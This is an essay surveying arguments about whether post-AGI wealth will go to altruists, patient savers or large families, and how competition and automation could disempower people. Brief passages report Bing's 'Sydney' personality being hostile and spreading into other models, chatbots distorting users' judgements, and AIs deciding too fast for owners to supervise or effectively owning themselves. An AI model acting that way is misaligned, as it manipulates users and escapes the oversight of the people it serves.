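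Billionaires should be a better test, since they have the least reason to worry about meeting their own needs. Forethought estimates that they give about $50 billion a year. If their $16 trillion earned a real return of 5%, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth, and $50 billion is about 6% of that. The giving estimate is rough, because it relies partly on a figure of $190 billion for giving in 2022 by everyone with more than $30 million, and assumes that billionaires, who hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, give at the same rate as the rest. Using Imberg and Shaban's newer figure for billionaires' wealth, $15.1 trillion in 2025, would raise the share of the return given away only to nearly 7%.

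Tax records suggest that the richest Americans give about twice the share of their wealth that Forethought estimates for billionaires worldwide. Balkir, Saez and colleagues found in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* that the 400 richest gave 0.6% of their wealth a year in 2018–20, or 11% of their economic income, a broader measure than taxable income. That 11% is far more than the 0.7% that people in high-income countries reported giving in the survey, so the very rich may well give a larger share of their income than their compatriots. But some of their gifts go to their own family foundations, which by law have to spend only 5% of their assets each year.

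Eleven per cent is also far below 99.9%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model divides all of a person's money between herself and others, whereas billionaires save most of theirs. Forethought thinks giving might be 20–50% of what they spend. Someone who has run out of things to buy may save first and give later, so much depends on where the savings end up. Charitable bequests in the United States rose by nearly 17% in 2025 after inflation, according to Fortune (2026). But billionaires will pass on about $6.6 trillion over the next decade, and Imberg and Shaban expect a sizeable share to go to their spouses and adult children.

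Giving has not kept up with the recent growth in fortunes. Forbes calculates that the 400 richest Americans have given $319 billion over their lifetimes, equal to 4.6% of their wealth. The figure was 5% a year earlier, before their wealth jumped by $1.2 trillion. A rise in share prices can make people much richer before they have decided what to do with the money, so one year proves little. A decline that lasted twenty years would be much harder to explain by this delay.

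Individual giving also varies widely around the average. Forbes data in ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026) show that Warren Buffett had given away $68 billion and still had $146 billion, while Larry Page had given about $100 million and had $270 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that MacKenzie Scott has given away 46% of her fortune by Forbes's count. All three have far more than they could spend on ordinary comforts, so satiation alone can't explain why they differ. As wealth becomes more concentrated, total giving depends increasingly on the character of a few people. According to Imberg and Shaban, 29 people held 27% of all billionaire wealth in 2025.

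Forethought concludes that today's giving is weak evidence against the idea that much greater wealth would raise the share that people spend on others, and this seems right. The figures make it unlikely that most billionaires have an *a* as large as one millionth, but a far smaller *a* could still matter eventually. If *a* were one trillionth, a person would give nothing until she had $1 trillion. Forethought expects the people who make decisions after artificial general intelligence to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. Someone with $100,000 now who became a billion times richer would have $100 trillion. With the same *a*, she would give away 99% of it, unless by then she had found a selfish want that never faded.

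### Why a small share might be enough

Altruists may not need most of the money. Christiano suspected that they would create most of the value in the world with only 1% of the resources. Suppose that altruists control a share *p* of resources and create *k* times as much value per dollar as everyone else. Their share of all the value is then

*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 1%, they create half the value if *k* is 99, and about 91% if *k* is 1,000. Christiano is therefore claiming that deliberate altruism is at least a hundred times as productive as self-interest.

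By the altruists' own standard, *k* should be at least one, because they could always copy what selfish people do if that worked better. Whether it could reach a hundred depends on what one values. A selfish owner might use a galaxy for monuments to himself, while an altruist could fill it with trillions of happy people. If twice as many happy people are twice as good, as Christiano believes, *k* could be enormous. But if the standard is outcome convergence, the owner's delight in his monuments also counts, and *k* could be much smaller.

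A small share could still pay for a lot of help that the recipients want. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be ten times as much as the whole world produces today. That should be plenty to end poverty as we know it, but it might not be enough for problems that grow with the economy, as factory farming has. Christiano's claim is also less comforting if the other 99% of spending does harm. For example, the suffering of a billion digital servants could outweigh a lot of the good that the 1% does.

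Altruists may start with a larger share of distant resources than their share of the population, because few other people today want things on that scale. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists might make up about one in a hundred of the people whose wants are roughly linear. It also warns that reflection and great wealth could give many more people linear wants, which would reduce the altruists' share.

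Altruists would then have to keep their share while others raced to settle space. The researcher Carl Shulman compares two neighbouring civilisations setting out at the same time. One wants to fill the stars with people living rich and happy lives, and the other wants only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out self-copying probes, which must already carry vast amounts of data for navigation and manufacturing. An instruction to create happy lives after the expansion is over would add very little to this. On Shulman's figures, it might slow a probe by one part in a trillion, leaving it about a hundredth of a light-year behind after a journey of ten billion light-years.

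The expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach, so the race would end with the two civilisations almost level. In an endless universe, even that handicap would eventually be decisive. To keep up, the happier civilisation would have to wait before building good lives. If it stopped to build them at the first stars it reached, its rival would take most of the rest.

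## Whose wealth grows fastest: saving, patience and family size

Altruists who care about the distant future could gain influence without persuading anyone, because they have a reason to save when others would spend. Over several centuries, a slightly higher saving rate can turn a tiny share of the world's wealth into most of it. If the savers live long enough, or can pass on their aims along with their money, the future will follow the preferences of a patient minority of people alive today. Everyone else, and most people born later, would have much less say.

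### Selection for patience

Christiano argued in 2013 that competition need not wear away kindness over time, though many people expect it to because ruthless people and companies will win. An altruist who plans well, like the happier civilisation in Shulman's race, will gather resources as eagerly as a selfish rival and help others later, so selection would not favour the rival.

This assumes that agents are goal-directed, meaning that they work out how to achieve a distant goal and then do it. Animals mostly survive and multiply by following drives that evolution gave them, without a long-term plan, so selection had to work on what they want. Christiano sees something similar in human organisations. Those that value growth for its own sake expand easily, while those that want growth only as a means to something else find it hard to expand without compromising their values.

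He also assumes that agents can pass on their values faithfully. Parents can't do this reliably, because each generation forms its own values. A foundation's aims drift towards those of the people it can hire. Christiano expects machine intelligence to change this, since people could choose the values of the machines that come after them.

If both assumptions hold, selection should favour patience. Patient investors earn more in the long run, people who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and people who care about government in 100 years will work on that instead of on winning today. Christiano expects that the long-term wishes that win out will resemble the moral views people profess now. By his own values, a bargain among all those views might be ten times worse than getting his way, but probably not a thousand times. He admits that he is judging mostly from the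 views of academics and intellectuals.

### How 1% becomes 96%

The economist Frank Ramsey described a version of this idea much earlier, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). He suggested that a society whose members discount the future at different rates would divide into two classes, with the thrifty enjoying all they could want and everyone else living at subsistence level.

Suppose that every investment returns 6% a year and that nobody has any other income. If people's satisfaction is the logarithm of their consumption, someone who discounts the future by 1% a year does best to spend about 1% of her wealth each year, so her wealth grows at 5%. Someone who discounts it by 3% spends about 3%, and his wealth grows at 3%. If the patient people start with 1% of all wealth, their share after *t* years is

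0.01 × 1.05ᵗ / (0.01 × 1.05ᵗ + 0.99 × 1.03ᵗ)

The group whose wealth grows faster would hold about 6% of all wealth after 100 years, 32% after 200 and 96% after 400, passing half after about 240 years. Starting with far less would only delay this. If the group started with 0.01% of all wealth, it would reach half after about 480 years.

But small, regular losses can erase this advantage. If the patient group loses two percentage points a year to careless heirs, taxes or theft, its wealth also grows at 3% and its share stays at 1%. If it loses three points, its share falls to about 0.02% after 400 years. Losing 38% of the fortune once every 25 years, roughly once a generation, has the same effect as losing two points a year.

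After 400 years, the other people in this example hold only 4% of the wealth, but together they are more than 130,000 times richer than when they started. If their preferences satiate, they could be almost completely content. They would lose out mainly if they wanted things that nobody can make more of, such as a particular beach, or if they had linear preferences of their own.

Less patient households would do worse if returns fell. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Households* (Robert Becker, 1980) models an economy in which capital earns less as it accumulates and households cannot borrow against future wages. The return eventually falls to the discount rate of the most patient household. At that return, everyone else would rather spend than save, so the most patient household ends up with all the capital and the others live on their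 wages.

Patience may not be enough if investors also disagree about what will happen. Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, studied an economy of bounded size in which people can trade on every possible event. An investor's long-run survival then depends on

ln *β* − *D*

where *β* is the weight she gives to next year relative to this year, and *D* measures how far her beliefs are from the true probabilities. Investors with a lower score than somebody else eventually lose everything.

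Suppose an event has an even chance of happening each year, but a patient investor with a *β* of 0.98 always thinks the chance is 65%. Her score is about −0.067. A less patient investor with a *β* of 0.96 and accurate beliefs scores −0.041, so he ends up with her money. Blume and Easley also found that this result can fail when people cannot trade on every event, as in real markets. Still, the example suggests that anyone saving for the distant future has to avoid being wrong about the world for a very long time, which is difficult.

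### When workers are no longer needed

Nobody in the savings example earns a wage, but in the real world most income comes from work, which has limited how much anyone could gain by accumulating capital. Trammell and Patel (2025) explain this in *Capital in the 22nd Century* with a desert in which a few people own all the oases. One owner who digs another well becomes richer, but if all the owners keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone who drinks it benefits. Likewise, extra machines become less valuable when there are too few workers to use them, and the workers' wages rise.

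Capital has historically received 20% to 40% of income in developed countries, so a patient minority that owned all of it would still have received less than half. But Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, expect this limit to disappear once machines can replace workers throughout the economy. In their view, machines will then stay useful however many there are, and nearly all income will go to their owners.

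They expect the world to end up belonging to people who start out rich, save a great deal, commit themselves and their heirs to go on saving, and take the right amount of risk. The Kelly rule sets roughly that amount by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose an investor can bet once a year, with a 60% chance of doubling her stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Under the Kelly rule, she would stake 20% of her wealth, which would then typically grow by about 2% a year. Staking half would raise her average return to 10% a year, but nearly all of that average would come from a few extraordinarily lucky people, and her wealth would typically shrink by more than 3% a year.

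Initial wealth matters because larger fortunes can earn higher returns. Their owners can pay for better advice and buy into private companies closed to small investors. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. In the savings example, everyone earned 6%, so the patient group could start with less and still overtake the others. If the rich earned 9% and spent 3%, their wealth would grow at 6% and the patient group would never catch up. Whoever was richest when automation arrived might then end up with most of the wealth, as long as they were patient enough.

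### Savers against people who prefer company

In June 2026, Trammell discussed this with Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, on Patel's podcast. Patel suggested that selection would favour people, firms or AIs with an endless appetite for growth. Imas replied that selection might instead favour people who prefer human company, because they are more likely to find a partner and have children than people who are happy with a simulated friend.

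Trammell thought the outcome depended on why people differ. Suppose two equally rich people tire of machine-made goods equally quickly, but one also enjoys seeing a human therapist. They have roughly the same reason to save, so neither should pull ahead. But if one of them never tires of what machines can provide, perhaps because he wants to explore the universe or greatly enlarge his own mind, he will save more and eventually own most of the wealth. If he can live forever, it may hardly matter that the other person has more children.

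Imas agreed that living forever would change a lot, but he doubted that many people want wealth for its own sake. He said past tycoons competed for admiration, and after making their money they bought things and built libraries. He also argued that if people had enough of what capital provides, returns on capital would fall and the rich would have less reason to keep investing. Patel replied that the tycoons built libraries because they were going to die.

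Imas accepted that someone who did want endless accumulation could come to dominate. Trammell's argument requires only a few such people, and they need not be greedy. Rivals who want to spread a religion or a political idea may have to keep up with each other, and a total utilitarian can always use more money. So Imas may be right that almost no one wants endless accumulation but wrong about who ends up with the money. His argument is much stronger if governments tax large fortunes or people continue to die, because then no exceptional saver's fortune can compound for long.

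In *Long Views Are Coming*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that long life alone would make people patient. He expects continued competition to produce organisations that plan effectively for the distant future, but thinks people today manage only modest plans over a few years. He suspects that poor incentives are partly to blame, because a bad five-year plan can wreck a career, while someone who makes a bad fifty-year plan may retire comfortably before it fails.

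### Why old fortunes disappeared

No thrifty medieval family's descendants own most of the world today, though the savings example suggests that compounding should have made this happen. Trammell explained on the podcast that past fortunes suffered "dissipation shocks", as heirs squandered the money or foundations spent it. Patel added that before index funds existed, it was hard to invest in the whole economy, and a family that missed the few most successful industries would fall behind.

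In *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, an online essay about investing for people 12,000 years from now, Hanson calculated that a 2% return over that period would multiply an investment by about 10¹⁰⁰, even after allowing for only a one-in-a-thousand chance that anybody would receive it. One commenter replied that the risk of losing everything recurs every year. If that risk is 0.01% a year, the investment has about a 30% chance of surviving for 12,000 years; if it is 1%, the chance is about 4 in 10⁵³.

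The writer Gwern argued that the risk is far higher. He cited an estimate that 99% of businesses and other organisations close within a century, which works out at about 4.5% a year. If each closure wiped out the organisation's wealth, funds earning 5% a year would grow by only about 0.3% a year on average. That calculation probably exaggerates the loss to investors, because they may recover some of their money when a company closes.

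But many institutions that their founders meant to last forever did lose everything. Gwern knew of no survivors among the endowed temples and hospitals of the Greco-Roman world, and very few among the thousands of waqfs, the perpetual charities of the Islamic world. Great wealth could also make an institution a target for seizure. The Catholic Church owned about a quarter of England before the Crown took its property.

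A fund can also fail without any disaster. The trustees of the American businessman Wellington Burt's estate invested it for almost a century of extraordinary economic growth. They paid out little and had no scandal, yet the estate shrank from the equivalent of about $400 million to about $100 million. Other funds keep their money but stop serving their original purpose. Gwern thinks that a loosely written charter lets later managers use the money for their own causes, while a rigid one may leave them doing something useless. This is Christiano's problem of transmission, and it affects even fortunes that escape theft and taxes.

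Trammell replied that the failures may not be independent. If a single event closes a thousand waqfs, we learn less about the yearly risk than we would from a thousand separate failures, so a new fund might still have a meaningful chance of lasting a millennium. Another participant said the yearly risk could become very low in future, for instance under a stable world government run by patient immortals. Both replies are reasonable, but they show only that a fortune could last, and the historical record still gives little reason to expect this of any particular fortune.

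Trammell and Patel expect fortunes to last longer after automation. Families already use trusts to stop heirs from spending the money quickly, and AI managers may be easier to bind to a founder's instructions. Someone who spent a fortune could never earn it back through work, so families would have a stronger reason to restrict their heirs' spending. If people lived much longer, they would not need heirs to share their aims. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they had not yet spent when they died.

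Laws could still stop patient investors' fortunes from growing. Under the 5% spending rule, an American foundation that earned 6% a year would grow at only 1%, more slowly than the impatient people in the savings example. If returns rose to 30%, the same rule would hardly slow its growth. Trammell and Patel therefore discuss steep taxes on capital and much higher minimum spending requirements, for individuals as well as foundations. They warn that owners could quickly move their investments to countries with lower taxes, so competition between states might make these policies fail if one government acted alone.

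### Large families

Population growth compounds, as money does. Suppose a group that makes up 1% of the population has three children per couple while everyone else has 1.5. The group doubles relative to the rest in each generation and becomes a majority after about seven generations, or roughly 200 years. But if half its children adopt the majority's way of life, the group's share stops growing.

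People from large families tend to have more children themselves. *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) modelled what would happen if this continued. In the model, birth rates rose over time because children from large families made up a growing share of each generation. However, low birth rates could persist if new ways of life kept appearing and drawing people away from their parents' habits. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (Collins and Page, 2019) added heritable fertility to population forecasts, which also raised the projected number of births.

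Parents can pass on a tendency to have children without passing on any particular moral view. They may pass the tendency on partly through genes and partly through upbringing or religion. The evidence therefore supports selection for larger families much better than selection for patience or altruism. This evidence also comes from a short and unusual period in which contraception and new careers transformed family life.

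Whether large families gain influence depends on whether influence comes from wealth or from votes. Trammell and Patel argue that if capital produces nearly all income, the best savers will inherit the earth, not people with high birth rates. Ten children who divide a fortune have no more money between them than an only child who inherits all of it, but if every adult has a vote, they have ten times as many votes. Trammell and Patel add that if governments succeeded in capping inequality, people with many children could inherit the earth after all. The policy that stopped patient savers from taking over would then strengthen selection for having many children.

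In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson makes the more extreme prediction that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will directly value having more descendants, whether biological or artificial. Someone who builds a useful bridge and has fewer children as a result helps people today, but leaves fewer descendants who are inclined to build bridges.

Christiano could reply that a good planner would put off building the bridge until competition was over. But if competition never ends, she may never build it, and she'll behave just like someone who wants only descendants. Patience protects her altruism from selection only if she can eventually spend safely.

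### What patient people might want

Patience is different from altruism. Forethought points out that someone can care equally about all future times and be entirely selfish, or be extremely patient in serving a mistaken ideology. Christiano expected people's preferences about what happens to themselves to die out, because people who care about what happens after they die have more reason to plan for the distant future. Very long lives would weaken this argument, because someone who expects to live for a million years can be as patient as any altruist and still want the whole future for themselves.

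Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, examines what happens if fanatics are patient too. Crawford borrows an equation from evolutionary game theory,

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*)

where *xᵢ* is a group's share of the population, *fᵢ* is the rate at which it spreads its values, and *f̄* is the average rate. A group's share grows whenever it spreads faster than average. If people who care about the distant future and broadly share Christiano's values face only short-sighted rivals, and always spread faster than them, their share approaches 100%.

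In another case, these well-meaning people start with 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start with 0.2% but spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The well-meaning group grows to just over 20%, then shrinks as the fanatics take over. After 20 periods, it is back to about 1%. An observer who stopped watching at the peak would think Christiano was right.

Crawford chose these rates to illustrate a possibility, and concedes that no group is likely to keep such an advantage forever. Moderate people may be better at cooperating and have a more accurate picture of the world. But movements such as Nazism and Maoism spread quickly in times of fear, and fanatics may be more willing to seize power by force. A mass movement can change people's values within a decade, whereas a saver with a two-point advantage needs more than two centuries to go from 1% of all wealth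 to half. So even if selection through wealth is real, it could matter little compared with persuasion and violence.

Crawford also doubts that patient people will outdo short-sighted ones. People who care about the distant future may hesitate to act drastically because they worry about the effects and about being wrong, while someone who cares only about the next few years may reshape institutions without such worries. This difference matters less if patient people can wait and keep investing, but it matters a great deal if an impatient person does something irreversible in the meantime.

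Waiting has another disadvantage. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models people with different discount rates who fund something that benefits them all. In the simplest cases, the patient funders spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later. Moving first gives the impatient funders an advantage, because they can pay for what they want now and leave the patient ones to pay for the future. Patient people might own a growing share of the world's wealth for centuries before the world became any closer to what they wanted.

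### Is there enough time?

If a patient group started with 1% of wealth and its wealth grew two percentage points faster per year than everyone else's, it would have only about 2.6% after 50 years. Forethought therefore warns that selection may not have time to work if people make the most important decisions soon and those decisions last.

Faster economic growth would not necessarily help. If returns rose to 30% and the two groups still spent 1% and 3% of their wealth each year, the patient group's share of wealth would grow no faster than before. It would grow much faster if the others spent more as their returns rose. For example, if the others spent a third of their returns while the patient group reinvested everything, the others' wealth would grow at 20% a year and the patient group's at 30%, and the patient group would own half of everything in less than 60 years.

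Trade could shift future wealth to patient people even faster, as Forethought notes. Someone who discounts money by 5% a year would sell a claim to $1 trillion in 500 years for about $25 today. To a buyer who discounts it by 1%, the same claim is worth nearly $7 billion. Patient people could buy much of the distant future's wealth almost at once, and the sellers would be glad to have the money now. This would require property rights and contracts that last for 500 years, which are hard to count on given the history of perpetual charities. If they did last, living buyers and sellers could both get what they wanted, but people born later would have had no part in the deal.

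## The case that competition and automation will override what people want

The arguments about altruists, patient savers and parents of large families all assume that whoever ends up with the wealth or the votes can decide how to use them. Critics doubt this for two reasons. Some think competition will push people into doing things that none of them would have chosen. Others think people will lose their influence once machines do everything that now makes people useful to employers and governments. Either could happen without the other. Foragers lost their land to farmers without any automation, and machines might one day make citizens unnecessary to a peaceful world government.

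### How farming spread

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He compares the outcome with what the most powerful actors would have picked beforehand if they could have decided together. Such a future could be good or bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone slightly disappointed, and competition that people set up on purpose, as when a government lets firms compete for customers.

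Farming is Assadi's main historical example. Farming feeds more people than hunting and gathering on the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly all foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers. Assadi thinks most people would probably have rejected the change, but nobody in the Stone Age could have organised a worldwide decision about it.

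Farming shows that a practice can spread across the world while making the lives of those who adopt it worse. The effects don't have to stay bad forever. Farming eventually made cities, science and modern medicine possible, and many people alive now are presumably glad of it, but the foragers still didn't get the world they wanted.

Something similar could happen to digital minds. Competition might favour those that love their jobs or those that are terrified of failing. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, digital minds might stop being conscious because consciousness didn't help them compete.

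### Wealth as a cushion

The modern world doesn't seem to be under this kind of pressure. Assadi observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and lighter rules might help their economies. Old constitutions and religious customs also survive without any obvious competitive advantage.

In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Robin Hanson argued that wealth protects people from their mistakes, so they can hold false beliefs, or values that don't help them survive, and still live long and happy lives. He thinks this freedom is temporary because it depends on income growing faster than population, which can't continue indefinitely. If income doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, but our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms to make things from.

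Population would reach the same limit if it kept growing. Ten billion people who doubled their numbers every century would outnumber the galaxy's atoms in about 20,000 years. People in most rich societies now have few children, but Hanson points to groups such as the Hutterites, a Christian community with large families, that grow much faster. He expects such groups to outgrow the economy until most people live near subsistence, unless a strong central authority prevents it. He thinks they will be basically happy. But they would have little to spare for art or strangers, and the growth in prosperity that optimists rely on would have ended.

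In *Forage vs Farm Future*, Hanson suggests that farming societies used religion, honour and strict social pressure to make people behave in ways that didn't come naturally. He thinks that as people get richer, they go back to attitudes more like those of foragers, with less war and cruelty and more sexual freedom. He expects this to continue for a while, but if competition lasts, he thinks the farmers' methods will be more useful to our descendants. His example is a religious "em", a computer emulation of a human brain, that accepts deletion when a more efficient version of itself comes along.

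For *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), Hanson asked three language models to list and classify 100 cultural changes in the West from each of four periods. Among the changes they could classify, 89% of those from the past century were towards forager ways, compared with 37% of those from 1400 to 1726. This is weak evidence, because the same models chose and scored the changes, and they may well have learned the theory from Hanson's writing. Even if the trend is real, it supports only the claim that wealth loosens the pressure, and leaves open whether the pressure will return.

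Hanson now expects adaptive behaviour to return through decline. He thinks weak selection lets harmful customs spread, and that our civilisation will probably fall and give way to others, perhaps built by descendants of the Amish and Haredi Jews. In *dreamtime drift* (2024), he wrote that his earlier essay had not considered how hard and painful that return might be.

One reader of the 2009 essay replied that whoever is in charge may restrict births when they start to cause trouble. This is a good objection, and Hanson's condition about central authority allows for it, so the forecast depends on whether anyone will have that much control. Assadi adds that selection has had little time to work in recent centuries, because a practice that wins with one technology may be useless with the next. If progress eventually slows, the same practices could keep winning for thousands of years.

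### Three ways out

Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future unless there is a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a large advantage for defenders over attackers.

A world government could ban practices that give an advantage to whoever adopts them but that nobody wants everyone to adopt. Countries might create one gradually by strengthening bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can refuse to help a state with civilian nuclear power but can't force it to obey. Or one country might conquer the others after a burst of growth. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. The government would also have to last, and even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable.

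Separate groups can sometimes cooperate without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting positions, moved along one spot each day, and enforced the rules themselves. States have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In harder cases, states might deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it, but they would have to trust the robots' software. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest had to write nuclear inspection software that looked sound but was secretly rigged. The winning program could wrongly identify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead.

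Defence could also become so easy that a group can ignore its competitors. Foragers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life long after farmers had taken over the continents, because farmers' ships could not yet reach them. The expansion of space might eventually protect groups similarly, as it does the happier civilisation in Shulman's race.

Assadi combines these possibilities into a minimum probability:

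P(*E*) ≥ P(no *G*) × P(no *C*, given no *G*) × P(no *D*, given neither *G* nor *C*)

Here *E* is an evolutionary future, *G* is a world government, *C* is strong coordination and *D* is a strong defensive advantage. Someone who puts each probability on the right at 50% gets a minimum probability of 12.5% for *E*. The minimum falls to 0.8% for someone who is 80% confident that each of *G*, *C* and *D* will be available if the earlier ones fail.

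This calculation ignores human extinction, which would make an evolutionary future less likely. It also assumes that competition always prevails when all three escapes fail. The real probability could be well above the minimum, because a world government might exist but do nothing about competition. So a low minimum isn't very reassuring, though a high one would be alarming.

Whether coordination helps also depends on what the competitors want. Two states in an arms race would both prefer to spend the money on something else, so a treaty can benefit both. A group that wants to expand for its own sake gains nothing from an agreement to slow down. Others would have to defend themselves against it, defeat it, or stop anyone from creating it. A government powerful enough to do the last of these could also suppress many harmless ways of life.

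### Why institutions serve people

Even without rivals like these, people could lose control of their own institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, shopping or going on strike. But these institutions also depend on people's work and thinking, so they suffer if they treat people too badly. We easily overlook this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI ended it, institutions could drift away from what people want even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

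The economy is the simplest case. People can buy coffee because they have money, which most of them get by doing useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US national output. Once AIs can make good business decisions, a firm that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. People who expect machines to take over an occupation will also stop training for it, which makes machines even more attractive to employers. Most people could then no longer earn a share of what the economy produces, and strikes would have no effect.

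Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas and customs that spread when people copy them. Harmful customs can spread too, but those that ruined their followers have tended to disappear with them. If AIs write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread without human followers, or while harming the ones it has. An early example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, these became training data, and unrelated models from other companies later behaved the same way after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and the pattern spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it does not yet show that culture can spread independently of human tastes.

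*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines a related problem: ordinary chatbot conversations can leave someone with a distorted picture of reality or with judgements that don't reflect their own values. Relying on a chatbot isn't necessarily harmful, and someone may be right to take its advice about a tax form. The danger for society is that people working with AIs might outperform people working alone while expressing values they would not otherwise hold. Important work could then drift away from human values even while humans were still doing some of it.

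States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reasons to build schools and extend political rights, and soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all these pressures. A government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies, use machines to police its citizens, and detect protests before they began. Elections might continue, but politicians might depend on AIs to draft laws and interpret existing ones.

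Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy institution can be relied on to correct a failing one. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, they argue, it would become even more powerful, because citizens would depend on it for money while it no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their profits to influence the state and public opinion, as tobacco firms did for decades.

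*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The criticism applies most strongly to the extreme case, in which human work becomes almost worthless. A long pause before that point would give voters time to respond, but they might not notice that they need to. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before machines can do the last few tasks. Several years of rising pay would therefore be poor evidence that workers are safe.

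### Richer, with less say

People can lose influence while getting richer, because their influence depends on the share of the economy's output they direct. Suppose an economy produces $100 trillion a year, and people decide how to spend $70 trillion of it. Production then grows a hundredfold, while their spending grows tenfold. Everyone is ten times richer, but people now direct $700 trillion out of $10,000 trillion, so their share has fallen from 70% to 7%. The rest might go toward building computers for other computers to use.

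Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They compare it to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions now reach more people than ever but who have little influence over the states they live in. Someone who mainly wants health, friends and a nice house might be delighted with her place in such an economy, but she would have much less reason to be pleased if she cared about what happens to the other 93%.

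Even the contented person has to worry about things in fixed supply, such as land. If every buyer spends a tenth of their budget on land, people's share of the land also falls from 70% to 7%. Each person would have ten times as many machine-made goods as before but a tenth as much land. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if this went far enough, people might struggle to afford food and energy in an enormously productive economy.

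*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence with no realistic way to get it back. This could happen to people even if they remained numerous and prosperous. The fall from 70% to 7% of spending would not be enough, because people with a working vote could still tax the rest.

### Who owns the machines

The other 93% of spending presumably belongs to somebody. If everyone held equal shares in the companies, people as a whole could control the economy without working. The actual distribution is very unequal, as Trammell and Patel show with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything.

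In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would also rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality could rise further still because people own different assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, and an ordinary house in Kansas City does nothing to help produce robots. Public shares should do much better, but their ownership has a coefficient well above 0.9, and 42% of Americans owned none in 2022. Differences between countries could also last longer if machines replace workers, because poor countries have usually caught up by importing machines that make their plentiful workers more productive.

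Trammell and Patel argue that if nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, a global tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, will be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) treats the forecast and the remedy as separate claims, which is sensible because someone could accept the forecast and still favour other remedies. Trammell and Patel themselves suggest making it easier for small investors to pool their savings and harder for fast-growing companies to stay private.

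Owning machines might not be enough to control them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AIs could make decisions too quickly and in too much detail for any owner to supervise, and that some AIs might in effect own themselves. If so, even if everyone held equal shares, people would receive an income without having much influence over what the companies did.

### Taxes, oil and wages

Goldstein and Salib think these warnings neglect how democracies would react. Voters don't want to starve, and if AI displaced most workers, most of the electorate would demand redistribution. People could spend the money they received, so companies would keep producing what people want even if machines did all the work. In the example above, a tax that gave people half of the machine-directed spending would raise their share from 7% to about 54%. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a similar reply, adding that governments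 could focus help on people who lose their jobs, and that people could still vote and regulate AI.

Much of the dispute is about oil states. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by AI to those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which get most of their revenue from oil. The paper argues that such governments therefore have no incentive to look after their citizens. It describes most of those citizens as living in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Gulf monarchies are better evidence for a different worry, that a government can give its people a comfortable life but very little say in how they are governed.

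Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison. They point out that Hazem Beblawi, the economist whose theory it comes from, was describing states that get most of their money from abroad and need only a few people to earn it. A Gulf government owns the oil and sells it to foreigners, whereas a government that taxed privately owned AI at home would depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production, much as workers can strike. Norway has a large and partly nationalised oil industry, but its government needs both voters and private companies and remains responsive to its citizens.

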